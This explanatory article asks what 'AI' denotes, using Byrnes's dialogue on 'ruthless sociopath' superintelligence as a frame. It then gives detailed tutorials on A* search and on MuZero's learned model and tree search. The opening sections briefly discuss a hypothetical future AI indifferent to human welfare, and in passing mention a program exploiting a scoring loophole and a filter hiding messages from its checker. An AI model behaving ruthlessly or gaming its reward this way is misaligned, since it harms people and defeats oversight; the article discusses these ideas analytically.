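# What counts as AI: A* search, MuZero, large language models, and the ambiguity of "AI" in risk arguments

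## Why one word covers such different programs

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer programs that do things for which people need intelligence, such as finding a route, playing chess or writing a letter. It is also the name of the branch of computer science that builds them. These programs work in very different ways. A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968, finds the shortest route through a network that someone has supplied. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, Go and dozens of video games without being given the rules. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections are adjusted during training. It is trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of a text, and is usually trained further to act as an assistant. People who argue about the dangers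 of AI often take evidence from one kind of program and draw conclusions about another, sometimes one that nobody has built yet.

In February 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue between himself and an imaginary optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that cares about other people's welfare and about norms only so far as they affect its own goals. He expects ASI to turn out that way unless someone invents new techniques. The optimist finds this very strange, because the only minds anyone has encountered are humans and LLMs, and almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths.

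Byrnes replies that AI algorithms differ from one another vastly more than humans do, since "'AI' includes everything from A* search to MuZero to LLMs". He considers whether A* is a ruthless sociopath, and allows that it does seem "rather maniacally obsessed with graph traversal", that is, with getting through its network. The optimist impatiently objects that they meant AI in the colloquial sense, the sort that qualifies as a mind, and not everything the academic discipline has produced. Byrnes then explains that he works not on LLMs but on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do), which he takes to be a system that learns from reward and plans ahead. He says that expecting it to resemble an LLM because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

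The optimist's correction is fair, since most people who say "AI" now mean chatbots. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) observe in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that public debate and financial markets largely equate the term with LLMs. The question about A* is a joke because A* holds no information about anyone it could wrong. But the corrected claim is about minds, including human ones, and no longer depends on the word "AI". For the purposes of the argument, a future superintelligence belongs in that class only if it shares whatever keeps most people and most chatbots from being ruthless.

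Byrnes's frogfish analogy shows that sharing a label doesn't prove that two things are alike, but his argument needs more than that. Whether a planner that learns from reward differs from an LLM as much as a fish differs from a person depends on how the two programs work, which a comparison with animals can't settle. Frogfish and humans also share backbones, blood and nerve cells. A biologist who works out how a signal travels along a frogfish nerve learns something about human nerves, though studying frogfish mating behavior would teach her very little about human marriage.

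### Four things that people call AI

The word "AI" covered different kinds of work from the start. Luccioni and LaCroix describe it as 1950s branding. John McCarthy and colleagues wanted a name for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that would appeal to funders and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. They put neural networks, automata, logic and language processing under the new name. The field never agreed on a definition, and Krafft and colleagues, in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), quote the view that the lack of one has probably helped the field "to grow, blossom, and advance".

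What people call AI also changes over time. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the physicist Sean Carroll that the driving directions on a phone come from a classical AI algorithm of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which no one now thinks of as AI. Appleton paraphrases the conversation in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* and concludes that people use the term for whatever is new, shiny and slightly beyond their grasp. An old program may therefore still be called AI in a university department but not elsewhere.

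The term "AI" has at least four current uses. In "She took a degree in AI", it refers to the research field, which Merriam-Webster's *artificial intelligence* entry lists as a branch of computer science. Alexa Steinbrueck studied the subject in Amsterdam from 2010 to 2013, well before ChatGPT. In *Talking about 'AI'* (2026), she complains that by 2026 the term could mean a technology, an industry, a marketing buzzword or even a worldview.

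In the sentence "the bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan", "AI" refers to a loose family of techniques. In *AI Snake Oil*, excerpted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that ChatGPT and loan software differ in how they work, who uses them, what they are used for, and how they fail. They ask the reader to imagine a world where the only word for all transport is "vehicle". When engineers in that world make a breakthrough in rockets, newspapers report that vehicles have become faster, and people call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive.

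"AI" can mean a product, as in "We bought an AI to answer customers' emails." A product comes with a price, terms of service and a company, and some of what people praise or blame in "AI" belongs to the company. For example, the firm that runs a chatbot service decides whether to store what users type. Steinbrueck points out that nothing in LLM technology requires storing it.

In the sentence "AI could one day outthink the whole of humanity," "AI" means a hypothetical future mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "artificial superintelligence" for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level, and notes that other writers define such terms differently. No one can inspect such a system yet, so claims about it must rest on theory or on inference from things that exist.

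"AI" can mean a seventy-year-old research field, a product with a monthly fee, or a technology that does not exist yet, and speakers can easily slide from one meaning to another. Luccioni and LaCroix object to speakers moving between entirely different kinds of thing without saying so, not to the word having several meanings. They also distinguish the lack of an agreed test for what counts as AI from the possibility that the things that count have no common nature. A committee could vote for a test, but that would not make the programs that passed it any more alike.

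### Some basic terms

Eleven plainer terms allow more exact statements than "AI" does, and all of them have everyday examples.

An algorithm is a set of instructions for getting from an input to a result. In long division, for example, anyone who follows the steps gets the right answer, even without understanding why they work. A trained model is a program whose details come from data instead of a programmer's explicit rules. To make a spam filter, a training algorithm goes through thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and adjusts a set of numbers until the filter makes few mistakes. The model is the finished numbers and the procedure for using them. The deployed system is what people use, in this case the email service with its inbox and junk folder.

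*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing the line in the same place for modern neural networks. The model consists of the architecture and the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the system adds other components, including an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over an application named AlienChat, in which the court convicted the developers of producing obscene material. It blamed the application, not the underlying language model, because it found that the components the developers had added led the model to produce the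 material.

An objective is the quantity that someone has set up a program, or the process that trains it, to raise or lower. A satnav's objective is minutes of driving, which it works to lower every time it runs by comparing routes and keeping the quickest. The spam filter's objective was the number of mistakes on the marked messages, and only the training lowered that number. The finished filter only gives each message a score. It does not look for ways to reduce its mistakes, such as hiding a message from the person who checks its work.

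A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. A thermostat has about the shortest policy there is: heating on below the set temperature, off above it. (Russell, in the conversation that Appleton reports, put the thermostat at the bottom of a continuum that runs up to humans and beyond, and located the difference mainly in how complicated a world the thing has to deal with.)

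The thermostat doesn't look anything up or try out options. Search means trying out possible sequences of steps to find one that reaches a goal or scores well. A traveller with a railway timetable who tests a change at York, then a change at Leeds, is searching. Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences in a model before acting, as two people do when they measure a sofa and a stairwell before lifting anything. "Model" has an older meaning here than in "trained model". It means a representation of how some part of the world behaves, such as the measurements of the stairwell. Sun and colleagues remark that this older meaning fits today's leading LLMs badly, since it is far from obvious what they are models of.

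A system can get its policy in more than one way. A programmer may write it, as with the thermostat. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by making actions more likely when reward follows them. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, but if it only ever gets biscuits beside the kitchen table, it may learn to sit there, even if its owner intended something else. Imitative learning trains a system to predict what humans do or write, then has it act out the prediction. A phone keyboard comes close to this when it suggests the word that people most often type next. A user who keeps tapping the suggestion will get a whole message made of predicted words.

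Byrnes holds that imitative learning, in his strict sense, does not occur in humans or animals, though people often learn by imitation in the everyday sense. When a person predicts what a friend is about to say, they predict sounds they will hear. To say the words themselves, their brain has to send commands to the larynx, and no mechanical step turns the prediction into those commands. For an LLM in its first phase of training, that step is trivial because the predicted word and the produced word are the same item.

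An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment and responds to the results. By this definition a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, because it turns when it hits a chair leg and carries on. Many writers use the word more narrowly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, reports that there is no widely accepted definition and instead looks for a combination of four properties, which systems can have to different degrees. The system can reach a goal without exact instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and makes and carries out long plans. A robot vacuum cleaner needs little human mediation but does very little long-term planning.

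A disposition, finally, is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is happening to it. Dispositions are hard to establish because the conditions may not have come up yet. A dog can be gentle with its family for years and then bite the first stranger who wakes it, without the family having had any warning, because they had only seen how it behaves with them.

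### Evidence about one program and conclusions about another

The dispute over the word "AI" matters because ruthlessness, in Byrnes's sense, is a disposition, and evidence about one program's disposition may not apply to another. If a chatbot treats millions of users decently, that is evidence about the LLM inside it, under the conditions in which those people used it. Whether it is also evidence about a future system that learns mainly from reward depends on where the decency came from and whether the future system would get its dispositions from the same source. Likewise, if a game-playing program wins by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, a critic who cites this against chatbots needs to explain what a chatbot has in common with that program.

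When the optimist tells Byrnes that he has no evidence for his view of ASI, Byrnes answers that there is "no evidence either way, at least no evidence of that type", because ASI would differ systematically from today's LLMs. People would then learn nothing about the systems that worry him from years of good experience with chatbots. But if he is wrong about that difference, he is setting aside the largest body of experience with capable AI that anyone has.

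The same kind of inference goes wrong in less dramatic settings. Narayanan told VentureBeat that much of his writing with Kapoor tries to explain why rapid progress in generative AI (programs that produce text or images) might imply nothing about predictive AI, such as the loan software. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on language technology in emergencies, warns that one umbrella term encourages the belief that machine translation and dialogue systems have the same capabilities, costs and problems. An emergency service could buy a translation tool because a chatbot had impressed it.

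Luccioni and LaCroix write that claims about one system called AI do not necessarily hold for another. Byrnes in effect says the same, but uses the point to criticize the opposite view. Luccioni and LaCroix think that talking about "AI" as one thing makes apocalyptic warnings seem more credible, and they regard those warnings largely as marketing by the companies that build the products. Byrnes thinks that the warnings are correct, and that careless use of the word is what makes people feel safe.

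## A* search: finding the cheapest route through a known graph

A* was first developed to get a robot across a room. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a rangefinder and bump detectors. It moved among large painted blocks in a few rooms. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. The US Defense Department funded the work. In its 1964 proposal, quoted in Nilsson's (2010) history of AI, the group promised machines for tasks "presently considered to require human intelligence".

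Finding a way around obstacles was one of those tasks. Shakey's computer held a grid showing where the obstacles stood. A program marked possible way points near their corners and worked out which pairs had a clear straight line between them. It then had to find the shortest chain of way points from the robot to its destination. Known methods could do that, but they became slow on harder problems. Nils Nilsson knew of a program for sliding-tile puzzles, by J. Doran and Donald Michie, that scored each position by how hard it seemed to reach the goal from there, and always continued from the position with the lowest score. He suggested scoring Shakey's way points by their straight-line distance to the destination. Bertram Raphael, who directed the work, suggested adding the distance travelled so far. Peter Hart concluded that using this sum would always lead to the shortest path if the estimate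 never exceeded the actual remaining distance. The three named the method A*, with "A" for algorithm and the star for its property of finding shortest paths.

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) presented A* as a combination of two approaches. Mathematicians had procedures that always found the cheapest path, but they cared less about whether a computer could finish running them. AI researchers wrote programs, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player, that used special knowledge of a problem to reduce the work, but these generally came with no guarantee. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Edward Feigenbaum recalls that AI already had workable ideas about heuristic search before the project, but no proofs about it until A*. The leading journals rejected the paper. Hart suspects that the editors sent it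 to mathematicians, who saw no difference between a graph with ten nodes and one with ten trillion.

### How the algorithm runs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads on a map. Each edge has a cost, which might be kilometres, minutes or money. Nodes can also represent states. In *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026), each node is a state of a puzzle game and each edge is a move. *Two Communities, One Problem* (2026) uses A* to schedule projects, with states of the schedule as nodes. In the 1968 paper, the program needs only a starting node and a rule that gives the neighbours of any node and the cost of reaching them, so it can build as much of the graph as it needs while it runs.

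A* keeps track of three numbers for each node n that it has reached:

- g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n.
- h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost of getting from n to the goal.
- f(n) = g(n) + h(n) is therefore an estimate of the cost of a whole route that passes through n.

The procedure is short:

1. Put the start node on a list of "open" nodes, with g = 0.
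2. Take the open node with the lowest f. If there is a tie, prefer the goal.
3. If this node is the goal, stop, and read off the route by following the recorded steps backwards.
4. Otherwise mark the node "closed" and expand it, which means working out the cost of reaching each of its neighbours through it. If a neighbour is new, or this way of reaching it is cheaper than any earlier one, record the cost and the step, and put the neighbour on the open list, even if it was closed before.
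5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a driver wants to get from town S to town G. The roads and their costs are S–A (1), S–B (4), A–B (2), A–C (5), B–C (1) and C–G (3). The estimated cost of reaching G is 5 from S, 5 from A, 3 from B, 2 from C and 0 from G itself.

| Node taken from the list | What A* records | Open nodes afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| S | A costs 1, B costs 4 | A: 1 + 5 = 6; B: 4 + 3 = 7 |
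| A | B costs only 3 through A; C costs 6 | B: 3 + 3 = 6; C: 6 + 2 = 8 |
| B | C costs only 4 through B | C: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| C | G costs 7 | G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| G | The search stops | |

A* returns S–A–B–C–G at a cost of 7. During the search, it first replaced the direct road to B with a lower-cost route through A, then replaced the road from A to C with a lower-cost route through B.

### Why the estimate must not be too high

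If the estimate for B is 10 instead, and nothing else changes, it exceeds the real cost of 4 from B to G. After A* expands S and A, the open list holds B with f = 3 + 10 = 13 and C with f = 6 + 2 = 8. A* expands C and reaches G at a cost of 9. Since 9 is lower than 13, it takes G next and stops, returning S–A–C–G. The route through B costs only 3 + 4 = 7, but A* misses it because the high estimate keeps B from being expanded before G.

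This cannot happen if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. To prove this by contradiction, suppose A* is about to return a route that costs more than the best one. Let K be the cost of the best route, and let n be the first node on it that A* has not yet closed at its cheapest possible cost. A* closed the node just before n at its cheapest cost, and in doing so recorded the cheapest cost for n. So n is on the open list, and g(n) is correct. Since h(n) is no more than the true cost of the rest of the route, f(n) is at most K. The goal's f is the cost of the route A* is about to return, which is more than K. But step 2 always takes the node with the lowest f, so A* would have taken n before the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

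In the example, n is B. Any admissible estimate for B is at most 4, which makes f(B) at most 7, so A* must expand B before it can accept a route costing 9. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also had to show that the search ends. They assumed that every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount, so a path that keeps getting longer must eventually cost more than K.

A* can still find the cheapest route when an estimate is too high. If the estimate for B is 5, A* may reach G by the expensive route first, but B is still on the list with f = 8, below G's 9. A* then goes back to B, finds the cheaper way to C, opens C again and returns the route costing 7. With these roads, A* returns a more expensive route only when the estimate for B reaches 6.

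People sometimes overestimate deliberately to save time. Weighted A* multiplies every estimate by a factor greater than 1, which makes the search favour nodes that seem closer to the goal. *A^SAR* (2025), which adapts A* to planning search-and-rescue routes, notes that the resulting path costs at most that factor times the best cost if the original estimates were admissible. In the example, doubling all the original estimates makes A* go straight from S to B and return S–B–C–G. That route costs 8 instead of 7, but A* finds it after expanding three nodes instead of four.

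### Time and memory

The original estimates save no work in this example. If every h is set to zero, A* expands the same four nodes in the same order, because all of them lie on the best route. The estimates would help if the map also had a dead-end village D at a cost of 2 from S, on the side away from G, with an estimate of 7. Its f would be 9, so A* would reach the goal without expanding it. With the estimates at zero, D's f would be 2, and A* would expand it before B. A national road map has many villages like D that the estimates can let A* skip.

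The 1968 paper proves that A* finds the best route, and also that no other method with the same guarantee and no better information expands fewer nodes. The second result requires the estimates to be consistent, meaning that the estimate at one node is never greater than the cost of getting to another node plus the estimate there. Straight-line distance is consistent, since flying by way of a third town is never shorter than flying direct. The result also requires that, when nodes tie for the lowest estimated total cost, A* happens to choose the right ones to expand. In *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search*, Holte (2010) examines the claim without these conditions as one of several mistaken beliefs about A*, along with the idea that a more accurate heuristic always means fewer expansions.

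The way A* breaks ties can greatly affect how many nodes it expands. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, gives a small grid with a corridor that leads to the goal and a cul-de-sac that doesn't. If A* settles the last ties in favour of the node that joined the list first, it expands 10 nodes. If it favours the node that joined last, it expands 27, because it explores the whole cul-de-sac. Flipping the grid about its diagonal reverses the result, so neither rule is better in general.

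However it breaks ties, A* must expand every node whose f is below the cost of the best route. *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, by Helmert and Röger, shows that on several standard planning problems the number of these nodes grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant. In one of these problems, Gripper, a robot carries balls from one room to another. The task is simple, but the robot can take the balls in any order, and each set of balls already moved is a separate node. With 30 balls there are over a billion such sets.

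A* usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store the nodes it has discovered, both to choose the next one and to trace the route back. Feigenbaum recalls that the largest machine the Shakey group could have bought from the computer maker DEC in 1966 had about 150,000 bytes of memory. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, described a search that stores little more than the current path. The program follows one path at a time up to a limit, discards what it has found, raises the limit and starts again, so it repeats much of its work. When the method is applied to A*, the limit is on f, and the search still finds the cheapest solution if the heuristic is admissible.

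### What people supply and what A* lacks

The programmer or user gives A* four things:

- a graph, or a rule for generating one
- the cost of each edge
- a start and a goal
- a heuristic

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael left the choice of graph and costs outside the scope of their paper, and wrote that anyone using a mathematical model must first make sure it represents the problem adequately. The guarantee applies only to the graph A* is given. If a bridge closed this morning and nobody has updated the map, A* may still return a route over it. If the costs measure only driving time, A* ranks a route past a school at half past three equal to any other route that takes as long.

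Shakey needed other programs to deal with everything that the graph left out. Its stepping motors measured its movement only approximately, and the errors built up, so the team fitted dark baseboards that Shakey could view through its camera to correct its estimated position. If a box slipped off Shakey's push bar, contact sensors detected this and a separate program moved the robot back into place. A* only planned routes in a model of the room, which people had designed and other software had to keep accurate.

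A* doesn't learn, either. It does the same work every time it is given the same problem. A separate training process can produce the heuristic, as in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025), but the search procedure stays the same. Its objective, the cost of the path, is also explicit and open to inspection, so the obsession with graph traversal in Byrnes's joke is just step 2, repeated until A* selects the goal node.

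### When an opponent moves too

Roads don't change while a driver plans a route, but in chess an opponent chooses every second move and wants the opposite result. The shortest path to checkmate is of little use if it depends on the opponent's cooperation. Chess programs have traditionally used minimax search, which selects the program's best move on the assumption that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program.

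Suppose that White has two moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to White. After the second, the replies lead to +1 and 0. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so minimax gives the first move a value of −5 and the second a value of 0. It picks the second, even though the first offers the best possible outcome. Once a program has calculated that the second move is worth 0 and that one reply to the first leads to −5, it can skip the other reply to the first. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning.

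Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, was built around this kind of search. Special chips let it examine roughly 200 million positions a second, but it could still rarely search to the end of a game. It looked ahead a limited number of moves, further in sharp positions, then scored the resulting position with an evaluation function, a formula covering factors such as material and king safety. The IBM team, with advice from grandmasters, designed most of that formula by hand.

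Deep Blue's evaluation function resembles A*'s heuristic, since both estimate what lies beyond the point the search has reached, but errors in the two have different consequences. A* will still return the best route with a very inaccurate heuristic, only more slowly, as long as the heuristic is admissible. Deep Blue's choice of move depended directly on the evaluation function's scores, and no simple condition on those scores could guarantee the best move.

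Techniques developed for each kind of search have still been useful in the other. Korf's method of repeated searches with a rising limit had already worked well in chess programs. *Enhanced Iterative-Deepening Search* applied techniques from two-player games, including tables of positions already examined, to the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. The best combination found the shortest solutions while visiting fewer than half as many nodes as Korf's method alone. But a program that solves the puzzle can find the whole solution before the first move, whereas Deep Blue had to search again after each of Kasparov's moves.

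## MuZero: learning a model of a game and planning inside it

Deep Blue's designers could describe a good chess position well enough to score it with a formula. Nobody managed this for Go, in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 grid. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, attributes this to the game's subtlety. Go programs had to learn to judge positions from data. From 2016, DeepMind, a London company owned by Alphabet, built a series of programs that did so with less and less human help.

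### What each program did without

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined a policy network that suggested moves with a value network that estimated who would win from a given position. Silver and colleagues trained these networks on games between human experts and on games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0.

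AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave each copy of the program only the rules and started it from random play. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games.

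AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules for three things:

- working out the position after each move
- excluding illegal moves
- recognising the end of the game and scoring it

MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced the program in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which *Nature* published in 2020.

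The common description of MuZero as learning "without the rules" is true in a limited sense. MuZero cannot look up the consequences of a move before playing it, but during play, ordinary game software lists the legal moves in the current position, updates the board and reports the result. The researchers also designed the format in which MuZero receives the board and represents moves. For chess, they included the last 100 board positions so that MuZero could predict draws correctly.

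### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which are neural networks trained together:

- The representation function h turns what MuZero has observed, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁).
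- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value: (p, v) = f(s). The policy is a probability for each action, and the value is an estimate of the reward still to come. In a board game, that means an estimate of the final result.

The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to look like a board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a value-equivalent model. For the people carrying the sofa, such a model of the stairwell could leave out the wallpaper and even the measurements, as long as it predicted which ways of turning the sofa would get it upstairs.

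MuZero seems to lose little by not learning to predict its observations. In one experiment, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) trained it to predict them as well. The model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero's behaviour did not change qualitatively.

### How MuZero picks a move

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling. *AlphaZeroES* (2024) explains that game programs did this by playing random games from a position and averaging the results. In the mid-2000s Rémi Coulom combined such estimates with a search tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies. MuZero keeps the tree but uses the value from f instead of playing random games.

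Suppose that MuZero has to move in a chess game:

1. It encodes the position with h. The resulting hidden state is the root of a new tree, and f gives a probability for each legal move.
2. Starting at the root, it follows the action with the highest selection score at each node, until it comes to an action that it has not tried.
3. It uses g to predict the result of that action, adds the new hidden state to the tree, and evaluates it with f.
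4. It goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each action on it, and includes the new value in each action's average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has run 800 simulations, then chooses a move according to how often it visited each one at the root.

The selection score for an action a is

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × c

Q(a) is the action's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the probability f assigns to it. N(a) is the number of visits to that action, and N is the total for all actions at the node. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits. Q favours actions with high average values, and the rest of the formula is a bonus for actions to which f assigns a high probability but which have had few visits.

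The following example uses invented numbers. After 25 visits to a node with two possible moves, √N is 5:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, Q | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Probability from f, P | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Visits | 20 | 5 |
| Bonus | 0.70 × 5/21 × 1.25 = 0.21 | 0.30 × 5/6 × 1.25 = 0.31 |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.86 |

MuZero selects B because it has hardly explored B, even though A has the higher average and the higher probability. If the simulation then reaches a poor position with a value of 0.25, B's average falls to (5 × 0.55 + 0.25) / 6 = 0.50 and its score to 0.77. A's score is still 0.81, so MuZero selects A in the next simulation.

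If the search stopped there, A would have 20 of the 26 visits. In training, MuZero often samples its move in proportion to visits to keep its games varied, in which case it would play A about 77% of the time. Visit counts are more reliable than averages, since a move can have a high average after two or three lucky visits.

Because the tree exists only in the learned model, the search can do things that the rules forbid, such as continuing past checkmate. Training deals with this by teaching the network to keep predicting the same value after the game has ended. MuZero also doesn't check whether moves deeper in the tree are legal, but the network soon stops suggesting moves that never occur in its games.

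### How MuZero trains

MuZero starts with random parameters and generates its own training data. In board games, the latest version of the network plays both sides, running a full search before every move. The training program stores the positions, moves, results and visit counts of the latest million games. It then picks a position from a stored game, runs the model forward five steps along the moves MuZero played from there, and compares the model's predictions with three targets.

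The reward target is the reward that MuZero received at that step. The value target in a board game is the final result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Atari games can last half an hour, so their value target is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. Each step into the future reduces a reward's weight by 0.3%, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.74 of a point. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

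The training process adds up the errors in a single quantity, the loss:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. θ stands for all the parameters in the three networks. The last term penalizes large parameters, and its constant c is unrelated to the c in the selection score. The training program repeatedly adjusts θ to lower the loss. For board games, the loss leaves out the reward error because there are no points before the end of the game.

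The policy improves because the search usually finds better moves than f suggests on its own. Training brings f closer to the search's choices, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The policy network therefore learns to imitate MuZero's own search rather than human players. In a board game, all the information about winning comes from game results, which train the value estimates that guide the search.

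Schrittwieser and colleagues used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man to test how much this process matters. They trained a network the same size as MuZero's without search, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

### Results in board games and on Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. MuZero used a smaller network and, unlike AlphaZero, had no access to the rules during search.

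*MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that increasing the search time per move in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds raised the program's strength by more than 1,000 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess. The paper compares this gain to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, improved at almost the same rate. This is good evidence for the quality of MuZero's learned model, because its errors could easily have built up as the search looked further ahead.

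The researchers also tested MuZero on 57 Atari games. In the table, 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score. R2D2 was the strongest earlier program in the comparison for large amounts of training data, and LASER was the strongest for small amounts.

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
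| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. Both versions set records, and the standard version beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

Despite these averages, MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, and scored zero in two of them, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so a program that learns from reward has very little to learn from until then.

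Search also mattered less on Atari than in Go. Performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and the trained policy played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. So a program's skill can come from planning during training even if it does no planning when someone uses it.

### Later versions and video compression

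The original MuZero assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, and it does not directly handle games with hidden cards, such as poker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several successors, including EfficientZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search samples actions. According to *AlphaZeroES*, it matches the best results in Go, chess and Atari, and does much better than earlier versions when it can run only a few simulations. *OptionZero* (2025) lets the search treat a learned series of actions as a single step. DeepMind also used AlphaZero as a basis for AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements.

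MuZero's first large commercial use was compressing YouTube videos. A video encoder must set how heavily to compress each frame while keeping the whole file within a target size. If it uses too much data on a person talking at a desk, too little may be left for the football highlights that follow. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained a version of MuZero to choose one of 256 compression settings for each frame.

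MuZero received a reward of +1 if it did better than its own past average on the same video and target size, and −1 if it did worse. If both the new attempt and the past average were within the target size, the comparison used picture quality. Otherwise, it used how far each exceeded the target.

On 3,062 five-second clips, the program needed 4.72% less data on average than the standard method to reach the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for smaller files saved 6.28%. The original version exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method. In one clip, it saved data over the first 140 frames, which left enough for a scene change near the end.

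The quality measure in the reward compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect how people perceive video, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The program improved most on the measure it was trained to improve, and viewers might notice a much smaller difference.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2022) that YouTube was already using the system for most of its videos. In the tests by Mandhane and colleagues, the program ran 200 simulations for each decision during training. Once trained, it had to choose settings quickly, so it did no tree search and took the setting to which its policy gave the highest probability.

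### MuZero compared with A*

Both A* and MuZero look ahead with the help of estimates, but people supply almost everything that A* uses, while MuZero learns most of it:

| | A* | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | graph, costs, start, goal and heuristic | possible actions, source of reward, network design, training method, and a game or other environment to learn in |
| What it learns | nothing | how actions change the hidden state, what rewards follow, how good a state is, and which actions look promising |
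| What training optimises | no training | prediction errors for reward, value and policy |
| What the search optimises | cost of the route | estimated future reward |
| When the search stops | on selecting the goal, or when no nodes are left | after a set number of simulations |
| Guarantee | cheapest route in the graph, if the heuristic is admissible | none for a limited search in a learned model |

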